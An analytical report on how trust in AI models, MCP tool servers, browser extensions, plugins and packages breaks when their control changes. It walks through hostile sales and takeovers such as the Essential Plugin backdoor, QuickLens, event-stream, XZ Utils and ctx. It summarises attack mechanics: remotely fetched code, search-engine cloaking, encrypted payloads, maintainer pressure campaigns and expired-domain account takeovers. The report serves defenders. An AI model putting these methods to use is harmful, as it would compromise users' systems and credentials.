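# Ownership changes in AI models, agent tools and plugins: what happens to trust when control passes

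## What is trusted, and what counts as a change of owner?

In software distribution, a *change of control* is any event after which a different party can publish under an existing name, whether or not the old owner agreed. It can result from a sale, a gift, a stolen password or an expired web domain. People and programs now fetch AI models, agent tools and browser extensions by name, often without checking them again after the first installation, and the name usually stays the same when the owner changes. How much this matters depends on what the user was relying on and how much the software can do.

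### The artifacts and where they come from

An *artifact* is anything one party publishes for others to download or connect to. A *registry* is a service that maps names to artifacts and distributes them.

A model repository holds the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the configuration files needed to run it. The best-known model registry is the Hugging Face Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, its repositories are folders under Git, a system that records each change to a set of files. A repository can therefore keep changing long after people have begun to rely on it. Repository names take the form Author/ModelName, and the part before the slash, which identifies the owner, is called the *namespace*. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. theCUBE Research's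 *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* put public model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026.

A *tool server* is a program that offers actions to an AI agent, such as searching a mailbox or creating a file, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic explains to developers that a server runs on the user's device or on the internet, and that each user's permissions match the access they already have to the outside service. A mail tool can therefore reach whatever mail its user can. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's blog, announced an official registry in September 2025, where maintainers publish descriptions of their servers for other catalogues to copy and extend. The code may be stored elsewhere. The sample entry in GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* points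 to a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, so that one tool depends on two names in two registries, and either can change hands without the other. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* cites a census of 17,468 MCP servers in the first quarter of 2026.

A *skill* is simpler. Agent Skills, the format's home page, describes a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At startup the agent loads only the skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and may then run the scripts. Anyone who can edit the folder can therefore tell the agent what to do.

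Plugins and extensions add functions to a host program, such as a browser, a code editor, or WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites. Packages are libraries of code that other programs build on. All of these tend to run with broad permissions. *JavaSith* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing extensions, notes that extensions for the editor VS Code run with the same privileges as the user, and that an npm package can run a script during installation.

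A change of control matters more when those rights are broader. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, scores an artifact's authority from 0, for documentation that nothing executes, to 3, for software that can affect production systems, credentials or the way a model serves its users. The score depends on how the artifact is used, so the same file may rate 1 in a disposable test environment and 3 in a company's live service.

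### What a user may be relying on

Someone who trusts an extension may be trusting its name, its publisher's account, the specific files, the process that produced those files, the people responsible, or the other users. A change of control affects each of these differently.

An artifact's name only specifies where a computer should look for it. Brandes's scale rates how well a reference identifies an artifact. A "latest" label or a public namespace alone scores 0, and a named package or model repository whose contents can change without review scores 1. A score of 2 requires a version number, a digest or an exact revision. The top score, 3, also requires supporting evidence, such as a verified signature.

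The publishing account is the login that can release new versions under a name, and users cannot always see which account that is. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared the public records of five package registries. npm names the account that published each release, whereas PyPI, the Python registry, names a publisher only for uploads that carry a signed attestation. The records that Santos-Grueiro queried for Maven Central, the main registry for Java, give the project's namespace but no uploader, so one uploader could replace another without changing the namespace shown.

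Other users trust particular bytes because they, or someone they believe, have examined them. Still others trust the build process that turns source code into a finished release. A *provenance attestation* is a signed record of that process. Checking the account and checking the build process can give different results. In July 2024, a release of the JavaScript package undici-types lacked the attestation that earlier releases had carried, while npm showed the same publishing account before and after.

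Users also trust the competence and goodwill of the people behind the software, the only thing on the list that a seller cannot hand over. These people are mostly strangers to them. npm's *The security risks of changing package owners* put the average npm package at over 2,000 dependencies (other packages it needs to work), and hardly anyone could name the maintainers of 2,000 packages.

So people rely on proxies such as stars, download counts, reviews and badges. Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* states that Google does not verify that reviews and ratings are authentic, although the number of ratings and their average help decide which extensions the store shows first. Even honest reviews describe past versions. In Brandes's view, which seems right, popularity increases the pressure on an institution to let an artifact in but provides no evidence for doing so. A change of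 owner makes these proxies even more outdated.

### Digests, pinning and automatic updates

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing any byte changes the digest, so two files with the same digest are for practical purposes identical. Matching digests show only that the files are the same, not that they are safe.

*Pinning* means accepting only one stated version, digest, host or signer, and refusing or flagging anything else. A pinned digest accepts only the same files, whoever owns the name, but the user misses security fixes until someone updates the pin. Pinning a digest also requires files to compare, and the code of a remote tool server stays on its operator's machine. The user's software fetches the descriptions of the server's tools at runtime. Mello, in *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount*, quotes the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani's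 warning that these tools can change after the user approves them, without notifying the user or asking for consent again. A client could pin the server's address and a digest of the descriptions, but it couldn't check the code behind them.

*Automatic update* is the opposite policy, in which the host program installs new versions as they appear. When a developer publishes a new version of a Chrome extension, the Chrome Web Store pushes it to existing users, as Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item* describes. A user with automatic updates is trusting whoever holds the developer's account at each release, including future holders.

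### How control passes

The simplest way to change an artifact's owner is to sell it. The old owner agrees, and the users seldom hear of it. According to the technology site Chipp.in, popular browser extensions may sell for five or six figures, and browsers do not announce the new owner. The buyer of the Essential Plugin portfolio of WordPress plugins inherited the seller's right to change the code, the seller's reputation and the users' automatic updates, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them*. The developer's details on the public store page may change after a sale. The *Under New Management* add-on periodically checks those details and shows a red badge if they differ; it has about 9,000 users, according to its Chrome Web Store listing.

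If the buyer acquires the company that owns the artifact, even that trace can be missing, because the same company account keeps publishing. Users then depend on an announcement to learn of the change. When npm, Inc. acquired the team and assets of ^Lift Security, a firm that audited JavaScript code, it announced this on its blog and said that the team was joining to work full time on security.

Maintainers also give projects away. npm recounts that the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, turned it over to another person, who then acted in bad faith. Control can also pass gradually, with no single date of transfer. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reconstructs how this happened at XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. A contributor under the name Jia Tan began with small patches in late 2021, became a co-maintainer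 while anonymous accounts pressed the lead maintainer to give way, and built a first release in March 2023. npm asked whether adding a maintainer should count as a transfer, and worried about the burden on projects if it did. Under the definition above it does count, provided the newcomer can publish. Users see at most a longer list of maintainers, and sometimes not even that. Google's *Share ownership* explains that a Chrome Web Store publisher can invite members who may submit new versions, while the publisher itself stays the same.

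Stores also move artifacts between accounts on request. For its Edge browser, Microsoft asks both parties to confirm and takes about three weeks. It lists organizational changes and project handovers as typical reasons. The old owner's name remains on the listing until the new owner publishes an update. Some of these transfers involve no change of control. For example, a developer who signs as CB (2024), in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, wanted to move some Chrome extensions only because of a new e-mail address.

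Stolen credentials let someone take control without the owner's consent, and the public record may still look normal. On 31 March 2026, an intruder used the lead maintainer's npm account to release two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. Santos-Grueiro notes that one of them, 0.30.4, carries the same account name as the maintainers' own 0.30.3. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* describes how an attacker can also take over an account without stealing its password, by registering the expired domain of a maintainer's e-mail address, recreating the address and requesting a password reset. npm periodically checks for expired domains and disables the reset when it finds one.

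When an owner gives up a name, someone they did not choose can take it over. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), which describes how attackers hijack abandoned addresses, explains that when a user renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old repository address to the new one. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old title, the old address leads to the stranger's files. A program that follows the address still uses the same one, though the files and their history may be completely different. Model names on Hugging Face have the same problem.

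A lapsed domain works in much the same way. Maven Central grants the namespace com.example to whoever proves control of example.com, and it does not withdraw the grant when the domain expires. The next registrant can gain publishing rights while the former one may keep them, so two unrelated parties can publish under one name. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu et al., 2026) found that 15% of Maven Central namespaces remained after the domain ownership behind them had ended. In 214 of these, it found publishing activity after someone had re-registered the domain. That figure measures exposure and does not establish that any of the 214 was an attack. Tool servers have both weaknesses in principle, because names in the MCP registry depend on either a GitHub account or a domain.

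### An invented sale

Suppose Ana, a programmer, has written Pagebrief, a browser extension that summarises web pages with a language model. It has 10,000 installs, a good rating, a badge from the extension store, and permission to read every page its users open. In March she sells it to a small company, and the store moves it to the company's account. In April the company publishes its first update to Pagebrief.

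| What a user may rely on | After the sale, before any update | After the buyer's first update |
|---|---|---|
| Name and store ID | Survive | Survive |
| Publishing account | Changes, though the page may still show Ana | Remains the buyer's; the page should now show it |
| Digest of the installed files | Survives | Changes, as with any update |
| Permissions | Survive | Survive; a request for wider ones may need approval |
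| Reviews, rating and badge | Survive | Survive, though they concern Ana's versions |
| Signing identity | Survives on the files already installed | Survives if the store signs all releases, or if Ana handed over her key; changes if the buyer signs with its own |

Real stores behave much like this. In *Question about owner change of the extension* (2022), a forum member tells Aleksei that a Chrome extension keeps its ID, reviews and ratings when its owner changes, and that existing users still receive updates. Patrick Kettner, replying to CB, adds that a transfer does not in itself affect the "Featured" badge or the creation date. The delay in the account row is Microsoft's rule for Edge.

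In March only the account changes, and every user's computer behaves as before. In April the digest changes too, but it would also have changed if Ana had fixed a typo. The company gains permission to read every page without the consent of any of the 10,000 users, a problem Make Tech Easier raises about real extensions. If the company had instead bought Ana's firm and kept using the firm's account, the account row would also have read "survives". A user who had pinned the March files would be safe from anything in the April update, but would also miss any fixes it contained.

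### Harmless transfers and hostile owners

Nothing in this story suggests that Ana's buyer meant harm. As far as anyone can tell, most changes of owner are harmless, though this judgement is based on people's ordinary reasons for them, not on a measured rate. npm gives the example of koa-router, a JavaScript package whose maintainer offered it for sale, against npm's terms. The package did pass to a new maintainer, and npm knew of no malicious code in it afterwards.

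Hostile transfers are hard to pick out because they are rare. If 10 of 1,000 transfers are hostile, a check that catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in eleven of every twelve alarms will soon stop checking them.

An owner who never changes can also turn hostile. Krishanu writes in *From Models to MCP Servers, Skills, and Plugins* that the npm package postmark-mcp, a tool server that let AI assistants send e-mail, behaved normally through its first 15 versions and reached about 1,500 downloads a week. The next version silently copied every outgoing message to an address that the package's own developer controlled, and an alarm that checks only for new owners would have missed this. Security writers use the term *rug pull* for an artifact that behaves well until people trust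 it and then becomes harmful.

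## What happened when plugins and browser extensions were sold?

The best publicly documented hostile sale is that of Essential Plugin, the WordPress portfolio mentioned earlier. Its founders, a team in India, began making plugins around 2015 and built more than 30 free ones, including countdown timers, image sliders and pop-ups. By late 2024 their revenue had fallen 35–45%, according to Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. One of the founders, Minesh Shah, put the whole business up for sale on Flippa, a marketplace for websites and online businesses. A buyer known only as "Kris", with a background in search-engine marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling, bought it in early 2025 for a six-figure sum.

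### The Essential Plugin backdoor

A new WordPress.org account for the business appeared on 12 May 2025. Between 14 and 16 May, the sellers' account made its last commits (recorded changes to the code), and the author's name in the files changed. The new account's first commit, on 8 August, contained a backdoor. The public changelog for the release, version 2.6.7, read "Check compatibility with WordPress version 6.8.2," but the release added 191 lines of code.

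For years the plugins had included a module that collected usage statistics from sites that agreed to it. The new lines made this module download data from the plugin owner's server and run any function the data named, with the inputs it supplied. Whoever controlled the server could therefore run commands of their choice on any site that had the plugin. The owner could send spam or code for stealing data later, so the 191 lines did not have to contain either.

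Nothing harmful followed for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026 the server began distributing malicious code. Austin Ginder, the founder of Anchor Hosting, traced the attack on one client's site. The plugin had downloaded a file whose name differed by one letter from a genuine WordPress file's, and had used it to write about 6 kilobytes of code into wp-config.php, the site's main configuration file. Ginder compared old backups and narrowed the time of infection to a window of 6 hours and 44 minutes on 6 April.

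The injected code showed spam links and fake pages only to Googlebot, the program that reads web pages for Google's search index, so site owners who looked at their own pages saw nothing wrong. The code looked up the domain of its controlling server in a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. If someone shut down that domain, the attacker could enter a new one in the contract.

WordPress.org permanently closed all 31 of the owner's plugins on 7 April, and the next day it forced a repaired version, 2.6.9.1, onto the sites that used them. The update disabled the functions that contacted the server, but it changed only the plugin's own files. By then the attack had added code to wp-config.php, a site file that stays in place even if the plugin is updated or removed. Infected sites therefore kept serving spam after the update until someone cleaned that file by hand. The added code was easy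 to miss because it was on the same line as a legitimate instruction. Ginder also objected that the update disabled the statistics module instead of removing it, and published versions of the plugins without the module.

The number of infected sites is not known. InfoQ reports 400,000 installations across the portfolio, and Shield Security's *shieldnotes 104* reports that the plugins were active on more than 20,000 sites, but both figures measure exposure. Of the sites Ginder looks after, 22 had at least one of the plugins.

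WordPress.org reviewed new plugins before listing them, but at the time a sale led to no further review and no notice to users, as The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* points out. The buyer's background and the Flippa listing were public, but a site owner would have had to suspect a sale before looking for them.

The method goes back to at least 2017, when someone using the name "Daley Tias" bought Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, for $15,000 and used it to insert spam for payday loans. Anchor Hosting reports that the same buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins this way. The best-known browser case is The Great Suspender (2020–21), which *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) calls the canonical example. Its developer sold the popular extension, and the new owner then updated it with malicious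 code.

### QuickLens, ShotBird and other purchased extensions

Two smaller extensions show how little time a buyer may need. QuickLens, which let people search for what was on their screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users, and ShotBird, a screenshot tool, had about 800. Both came from the same developer, who traded as BuildMelon, and both seem to have carried the "Featured" badge, which Google gives to selected extensions. ShotBird received its badge in January 2025. The security firm Annex Security, which analysed QuickLens, described it as a "Featured," reviewed extension that had changed hands.

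The Hacker News reports that the developer listed QuickLens for sale on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. That suggests the developer built it to sell, which is ordinary for software. The Chrome Web Store page showed a new owner on 1 February 2026, and the hostile update followed on 17 February.

QuickLens still worked as before after that update, but it also removed some of the security instructions that websites send to the browser, including ones that limit which scripts may run on a page. Every five minutes it checked an outside server for new code, which it saved and then ran on each page the user opened. It did this by creating an invisible one-pixel image and setting the code to run when the image loaded. The malicious code never appears in the extension's files, as John Tuckner of Annex Security pointed out, so a reviewer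 who read them would have found a function that creates images.

The date of ShotBird's transfer is less exact. monxresearch-sec (2026), in *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist*, found that an archived copy of the store page from 9 December 2025 still listed the original developer. By early March 2026 the page gave a different contact address, and the extension was recording what people typed into web forms, including passwords and card numbers, and displaying fake notices that Chrome needed updating. Windows users who accepted the update received a program containing Google's real Chrome installer and a second component, which downloaded code designed to look for saved passwords and browser data. The researcher noticed only because the attackers had left their debugging messages switched on, and the messages appeared in the browser's developer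 console on every site. The extension became unavailable in the store on 9 March, a day or two after the researcher reported it.

monxresearch-sec attributes both extensions to the same attackers, since the two used nearly identical control servers and similar fake updates. QuickLens turned up again in August, in Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, a report from the security company Socket. Of those 19 extensions the attackers had built 14 themselves and acquired five from legitimate developers, CyberInsider reports. Smith, in *Superior*, names the five, and QuickLens is among them. ShotBird is not, so if monxresearch-sec is right about the attackers, they bought at least six.

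The largest of the five was Enable Right Click & Copy, which had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the attackers added the malicious code. They could send any of 16 modules to an installed copy. Some emptied cryptocurrency wallets, and others took over logged-in sessions at exchanges or imitated the recovery pages of hardware wallets. Smith notes that about 80,000 people had the extension, but that this figure doesn't establish how many lost money. With the 14 extensions they made themselves, the attackers published clean versions and waited for users before adding the malware, a wait they avoided when they bought an extension.

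### How long the buyers waited

A hostile sale involves one delay between the transfer and the first hostile release, and another between that release and the harm. LayerX, a browser security company, provides the best evidence on the first delay. It investigated a group of Chrome extensions that had all gained the same mechanism for rewriting web pages on instructions from a remote server. For eight of them, it published the dates of the ownership change and the malicious version. The eight had about 159,000 installations in total, including 100,000 for PaperPanda, a tool for finding research papers.

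| Case | From transfer to hostile release | From hostile release to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Essential Plugin | 88 days, counted from the creation of the new account | 240 days |
| QuickLens | 16 days | No dormant period reported |
| ShotBird | 86 days at most | No dormant period reported |
| LayerX's eight extensions | 4 to 134 days, with a median of 31 | No dormant period reported |

LayerX says the malicious code arrived "immediately after" the transfers, but its own dates only partly support this. In four of the eight cases, the new owner waited more than a month. After each of the eight transfers, someone registered the web domain that the attackers would use to control the extension, and the hostile version came out 2 to 11 days later. The new owners apparently held the extensions until they were ready to use them, then set up a server and published within days.

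These figures probably understate the wait after each sale, because the public record shows when an account or store page changed, not when the buyer paid. For example, Kris bought Essential Plugin in early 2025, but the new account dates from May.

The second delay is largely up to the buyer. Essential Plugin, QuickLens and the LayerX extensions all fetched instructions from a server, so once the update was installed, the owner could start the attack at any time without publishing another update. Most of these buyers seem to have started soon. Kris waited eight months, by which time version 2.6.7 had a long record of causing no trouble. Anyone who read the code during that time could have found the backdoor, but nobody raised the alarm until the attack had begun.

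A quiet period after a sale is therefore weak evidence that the buyer is honest. A user who watched each of LayerX's eight extensions for 31 days after the transfer would have caught four of them. With Essential Plugin, the same user would have stopped watching two months before the backdoor arrived and almost ten months before it did any damage.

### What buyers pay and why authors sell

A free extension with 50,000 users may earn its author nothing, but its owner can use it to deliver code to 50,000 browsers. Much of the market for extensions exists because that access is worth more to buyers than the extension earns its author.

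*Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (Krebs, 2021) reports that as an extension gains users, its author spends more time on updates and support requests but has few ways to be paid for the work. Google had announced in 2020 that it was ending one of those ways, paid extensions in its store. More than 100,000 of the roughly 150,000 extensions listed on the tracking site chrome-stats.com were effectively abandoned or had not been updated in over two years, and their authors had little reason to refuse an offer to buy them.

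Some offers left the author in charge of the extension. Infatica, a Singapore company, paid authors to include code that routed its customers' web traffic through the browsers of the extension's users. Websites then saw the user's internet address instead of the customer's. Infatica looked for extensions with at least 50,000 users and paid $15 to $45 a month for every 1,000 active users, or $750 to $2,250 a month for an extension of the minimum size. Krebs found Infatica's code in at least three dozen extensions.

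Hao Nguyen, who created ModHeader, a tool for web developers with more than 400,000 users at the time, told Krebs about failing for ten years to make money from it. Nguyen tried advertising and removed it when users protested. The Infatica deal would have brought in at least $1,500 a month, but bad reviews came within days and Nguyen removed Infatica's code too. Users had some power because Nguyen still cared about their opinion, which matters much less to a buyer who plans to exploit an extension and then abandon it.

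Public price lists like Infatica's are hard to find for later years, but extensions can still earn money from their users. Tuckner (2026), in *Searchjacked*, counted 319 browser extensions with 13.4 million users that redirected people's searches and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. Anyone who buys an extension can try the same. At Infatica's 2021 rates, the 70,000 Chrome users of Enable Right Click & Copy would have earned its owner $1,050 to $3,150 a month. QuickLens would have earned at most $315, which may be why its buyers turned to theft. An attacker who empties cryptocurrency wallets needs only a few victims to recover the price of a small extension.

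Prices for whole products vary enormously. CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* describes an experiment at the low end, in which Tuckner bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, plus a $5 fee to transfer it in the Chrome Web Store. Within hours of submitting an update, Tuckner was sending new code to the existing users. The code harmlessly redirected one web address to a Rick Astley video, but the same permission would have let Tuckner redirect a company's login page to a copy that steals passwords. Chrome warns users about an update only when it asks for new permissions, and the extension already had the one it needed.

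The Display Widgets buyer paid 7.5 cents per installation. The "six figures" paid for Essential Plugin was probably about $225,000, or around 56 cents per installation. This estimate assumes that Essential Plugin is an unnamed plugin business listed as sold on Flippa, which seems very likely. Flippa's *From Plugin to Payday*, a case study of the Essential Plugin sale, gives revenue of $91,667 for 2024 and a profit margin of 76%. The unnamed business has the same founding year, broker and margin, and its monthly profit of $5,806 is exactly what the case study's figures imply. Its listing put the business at 3.2 times its annual profit, which gives the $225,000.

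The price was also normal for a small company. At 2024 profits, an honest buyer would have recovered the money in a little over three years, or perhaps longer because revenue was falling. Flippa also reports a six-figure sale of WPGetAPI, a plugin with only about 6,000 active installations, or more than $16 per installation. It had 500 to 600 paying users, whose subscriptions brought in thousands of dollars a month.

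So a high price may only mean that the product earns money. When a product earns nothing, it is harder to find an innocent reason for buying it. Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision* describes the sale of an extension that had taken an hour to write, to a stranger who made a four-figure offer. An honest developer could have spent an hour writing a similar one and saved the money. Only the users were hard to copy, and a month after the transfer the new owners added advertising.

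### How many sales end well?

Nobody appears to have measured how often extensions become malicious after being sold. Researchers usually start from an extension that has turned malicious and look back for a change of owner, as LayerX did. That method can only show how often malicious extensions had recently been sold. To measure what happens after sales, someone would have to list all the sales in some period and follow every extension sold, and the stores do not publish such a list.

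Some individual stories describe sales that went well. In Starter Story's *How We Acquired A WordPress Plugin And Grew Revenue 50%*, a buyer explains that the founder had run the plugin as a successful hobby and simply wanted the time back. Such stories come from people who are pleased with a deal, often soon after it. Flippa's case study of Essential Plugin, for example, came out in July 2025, a month before the buyer planted the backdoor. Anyone counting harmless sales would have to follow them for a year or more, because 328 days passed between the new account and the attack in the Essential Plugin case.

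Other sales have led to advertising rather than theft. Dark Mode Google Docs, an extension with about 500,000 installations, gained an advertising banner shortly after a change of owner. In *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*, Mosajjal compared the versions before and after and found that the parts of the extension that run on web pages and in the background were identical. The banner appeared only in the extension's own pop-up window and advertised another extension. When a user opened the window, the extension sent the advertiser the time and an identifier for the banner. Mosajjal found no password theft and argues that calling the extension spyware would go too far. The new owner still has the extension's broad access to web pages and could use it in a later release.

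Matt Frisbie, the developer of the Under New Management add-on, is quoted in *look what just popped up on my radar* as saying that buyers of extensions almost always mean to cheat the existing users. He knows the trade well, but this is his opinion and isn't based on a count. It is compatible with the earlier judgement that most changes of owner are harmless, because that judgement also covers routine transfers without a sale, while Frisbie is talking about strangers who offer money for extensions. An honest buyer has little reason to pay for an extension that has no revenue, so a large share of these buyers could well be hostile.

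It is uncertain whether the browser extension ModHeader was sold. Users and press reports suggested in 2023 that it had changed hands. Google removed the extension from its store in July 2026, when it had about 900,000 users, after *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension* (Kelly, Moor and colleagues, 2026) reported dormant code for collecting the names of the websites people visited. Kelly and colleagues traced the extension's servers and proved that the code came from the official store, but they treat the change of owner as unconfirmed and make no claim about Nguyen's intentions. ModHeader therefore can't be counted as either a sale to a hostile buyer or a case of an existing owner turning hostile.

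## What happened when maintainers gave projects away or let names lapse?

Many open-source packages earn no money, so a maintainer who loses interest in one has nothing to sell. Some maintainers give the project to a volunteer. Others stop maintaining it and eventually let the e-mail domain behind their account expire, or they delete the package. Attackers have exploited all three situations without having to buy the project.

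### event-stream

In 2018, a volunteer using the name right9ctrl took over the event-stream package. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the package's author transferred ownership after right9ctrl had made a series of useful contributions. In early September, right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added one dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream.

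The harmful code was in flatmap-stream, most of it encrypted. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code read the description of the program that was using it and tried that text as the decryption key. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, worked, so nothing happened on other developers' computers. When Copay's developers built a new release, the decrypted code added itself to the finished app. On users' devices, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to a server. Copay first said no affected build had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

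The malicious code was downloaded 8 million times before it was discovered, according to *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) by the security company Snyk. Almost none of these downloads did any damage, which helped the code stay hidden. An odd deprecation warning in another developer tool eventually led to its discovery. Snyk's *malicious code found in npm package event stream* reports that on 20 November, about two and a half months after the release, a user named Ayrton Sparling raised the alarm about the strange dependency. npm's security team heard of it on 26 November, removed the dependency and version 3.3.6 of event-stream, and took ownership of the package.

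### XZ Utils

The person or group behind "Jia Tan" spent more than two years on XZ Utils, a project with a single maintainer, Lasse Collin, and a small community. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, a settings file for code editors, to 29 October 2021. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems limited how much work was possible, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. For another two weeks, Kumar and a second account, Dennis Ens, kept demanding a new maintainer. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already."

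Jia Tan, the new co-maintainer, could change the code directly by the end of December 2022 and added the backdoor on 23 February 2024. Przymus and Durieux (2025) found in *Wolves in the Repository* that Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including the translations and the build system.

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not need XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops their services, and this brought in XZ's library. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data for the compressor. The script that extracted it was only in the archive that distributions download, so someone reading the public repository would not have found the script. Once OpenSSH loaded the library, the backdoor replaced a function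 that checks cryptographic signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor partly by luck. Freund's warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes errors from a memory-checking tool and logins that used too much processor time. It was published on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then the release had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on XZ, so the backdoor could have spread much further if it had gone unnoticed for a few more months.

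Collin could take the project back because he had kept control of its web domain. The project's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, records clean releases on 29 May 2024. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, old copies were still online in August 2025, when researchers at the security company Binarly found the backdoor in a dozen Debian images on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-made software environments.

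### What a background check could have shown

If Collin had looked into Jia Tan's earlier work in 2022, most of it would have been reassuring. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early study of the attack, reported nothing known to be malicious in Jia Tan's first contributions to XZ. One bad sign was a 2021 change to libarchive, a library for reading archive files, in which Jia Tan replaced a function with a less secure version. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* reports that the change looks suspicious in retrospect and that no one noticed it at the time. Even a careful reader might have attributed it to inexperience.

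The identities of the people involved were a better clue. Jia Tan's GitHub account dated only from January 2021. Many of the e-mail addresses used in the pressure campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in collections of leaked data. Cox credits this observation to the journalist Brian Krebs.

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, tested whether public contribution records alone could have singled out Jia Tan among contributors to XZ and 19 other projects that systemd uses. The first search looked for fairly recent contributors who had begun merging their own changes, without anyone else's review, within two years of joining. Out of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, it found Jia Tan and three legitimate contributors. The second search looked for people who had written a large share of a project's changes in a short part of its history. It also found Jia Tan and three legitimate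 contributors, one of whom was also in the first search's results.

The person in both sets of results was a newcomer to PCRE2, a library for searching text. The newcomer started merging unreviewed changes after two months and merged 43 of them. Jia Tan waited ten months and merged 24, so by that measure an ordinary handover looked worse than Jia Tan's attack on XZ. The newcomer had become PCRE2's principal maintainer after meeting the previous one in person, and worked for a large American technology company.

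Nealon chose the search criteria already knowing Jia Tan's record, so the test doesn't show how well those criteria would catch a different attacker. The search also raised false alarms about five legitimate contributors. Nealon cleared all five, mostly by finding an employer's e-mail address or a name on a project's list of maintainers, whereas Jia Tan wrote from a Gmail account.

By checking in 2022, Collin could therefore have learned that nobody seemed able to vouch for Jia Tan, and that the people demanding a new maintainer had no visible history. He couldn't have learned that Jia Tan meant harm. As Nealon points out, honest contributors also use pseudonyms and may have little other presence online. Collin would have had to turn away a productive volunteer for a reason that applies to many good ones. The event-stream author would have faced much the same choice about a useful contributor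 known only by a username.

Watching newcomers after they gain access may be more practical. The search for unreviewed changes could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, too late to prevent the promotion but 14 months before the backdoor.

### Expired e-mail domains

ctx was a small Python package with no new release since December 2014. Its owner's PyPI account used an e-mail address at a domain that had since expired, which left it open to the password-reset takeover described earlier.

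Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* reports that on 14 May 2022 someone registered the domain at 18:40, reset the account's password at 18:52 and uploaded the first malicious release at 19:18. The account had no second login step, such as a code from a phone, so control of the e-mail address was enough to reset the password and get in.

The new releases collected the computer's environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords and cloud keys) and sent them to an outside server. PyPI removed the package on 24 May, after several people reported it. PyPI estimated that the malicious versions were downloaded 27,000 times, but it attributed most of the increase in downloads to mirrors, servers that copy the registry automatically, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller. PortSwigger, a web security company, reported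 that the person responsible claimed to have deleted the data.

A user who had pinned the digests of the 2014 files would have been safe. Pinning only the version number was riskier, because two of the malicious files reused the old number, 0.1.2, and added a build number. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The rule seems to inconvenience few honest maintainers, as only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

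PyPI also began checking for expired domains in 2025. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (PyPI, 2025) explains that a domain's owner typically has up to 45 days after expiry to renew it at the normal price, then another 30 days to recover it for a higher fee. When a domain enters that 30-day period, PyPI stops treating e-mail addresses there as verified and sends no password resets to them, so a stranger who later registers the domain won't receive any. By August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first round.

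npm's similar check, mentioned earlier, covers a real weakness too. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that in 2023 researchers found an npm package with about 4 million weekly installations open to this kind of takeover, and warned its maintainer in time.

PyPI does not detect when a domain changes hands without expiring, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. The buyer can still receive mail sent to the old owner's address. Every PyPI account active since the start of 2024 has a second login step, so an attacker who controls the e-mail address would also need to get past that step or persuade PyPI's staff to restore access. The staff may ask for proof from the user's accounts on other services, but the attacker may be able to use the e-mail address to take over those accounts too.

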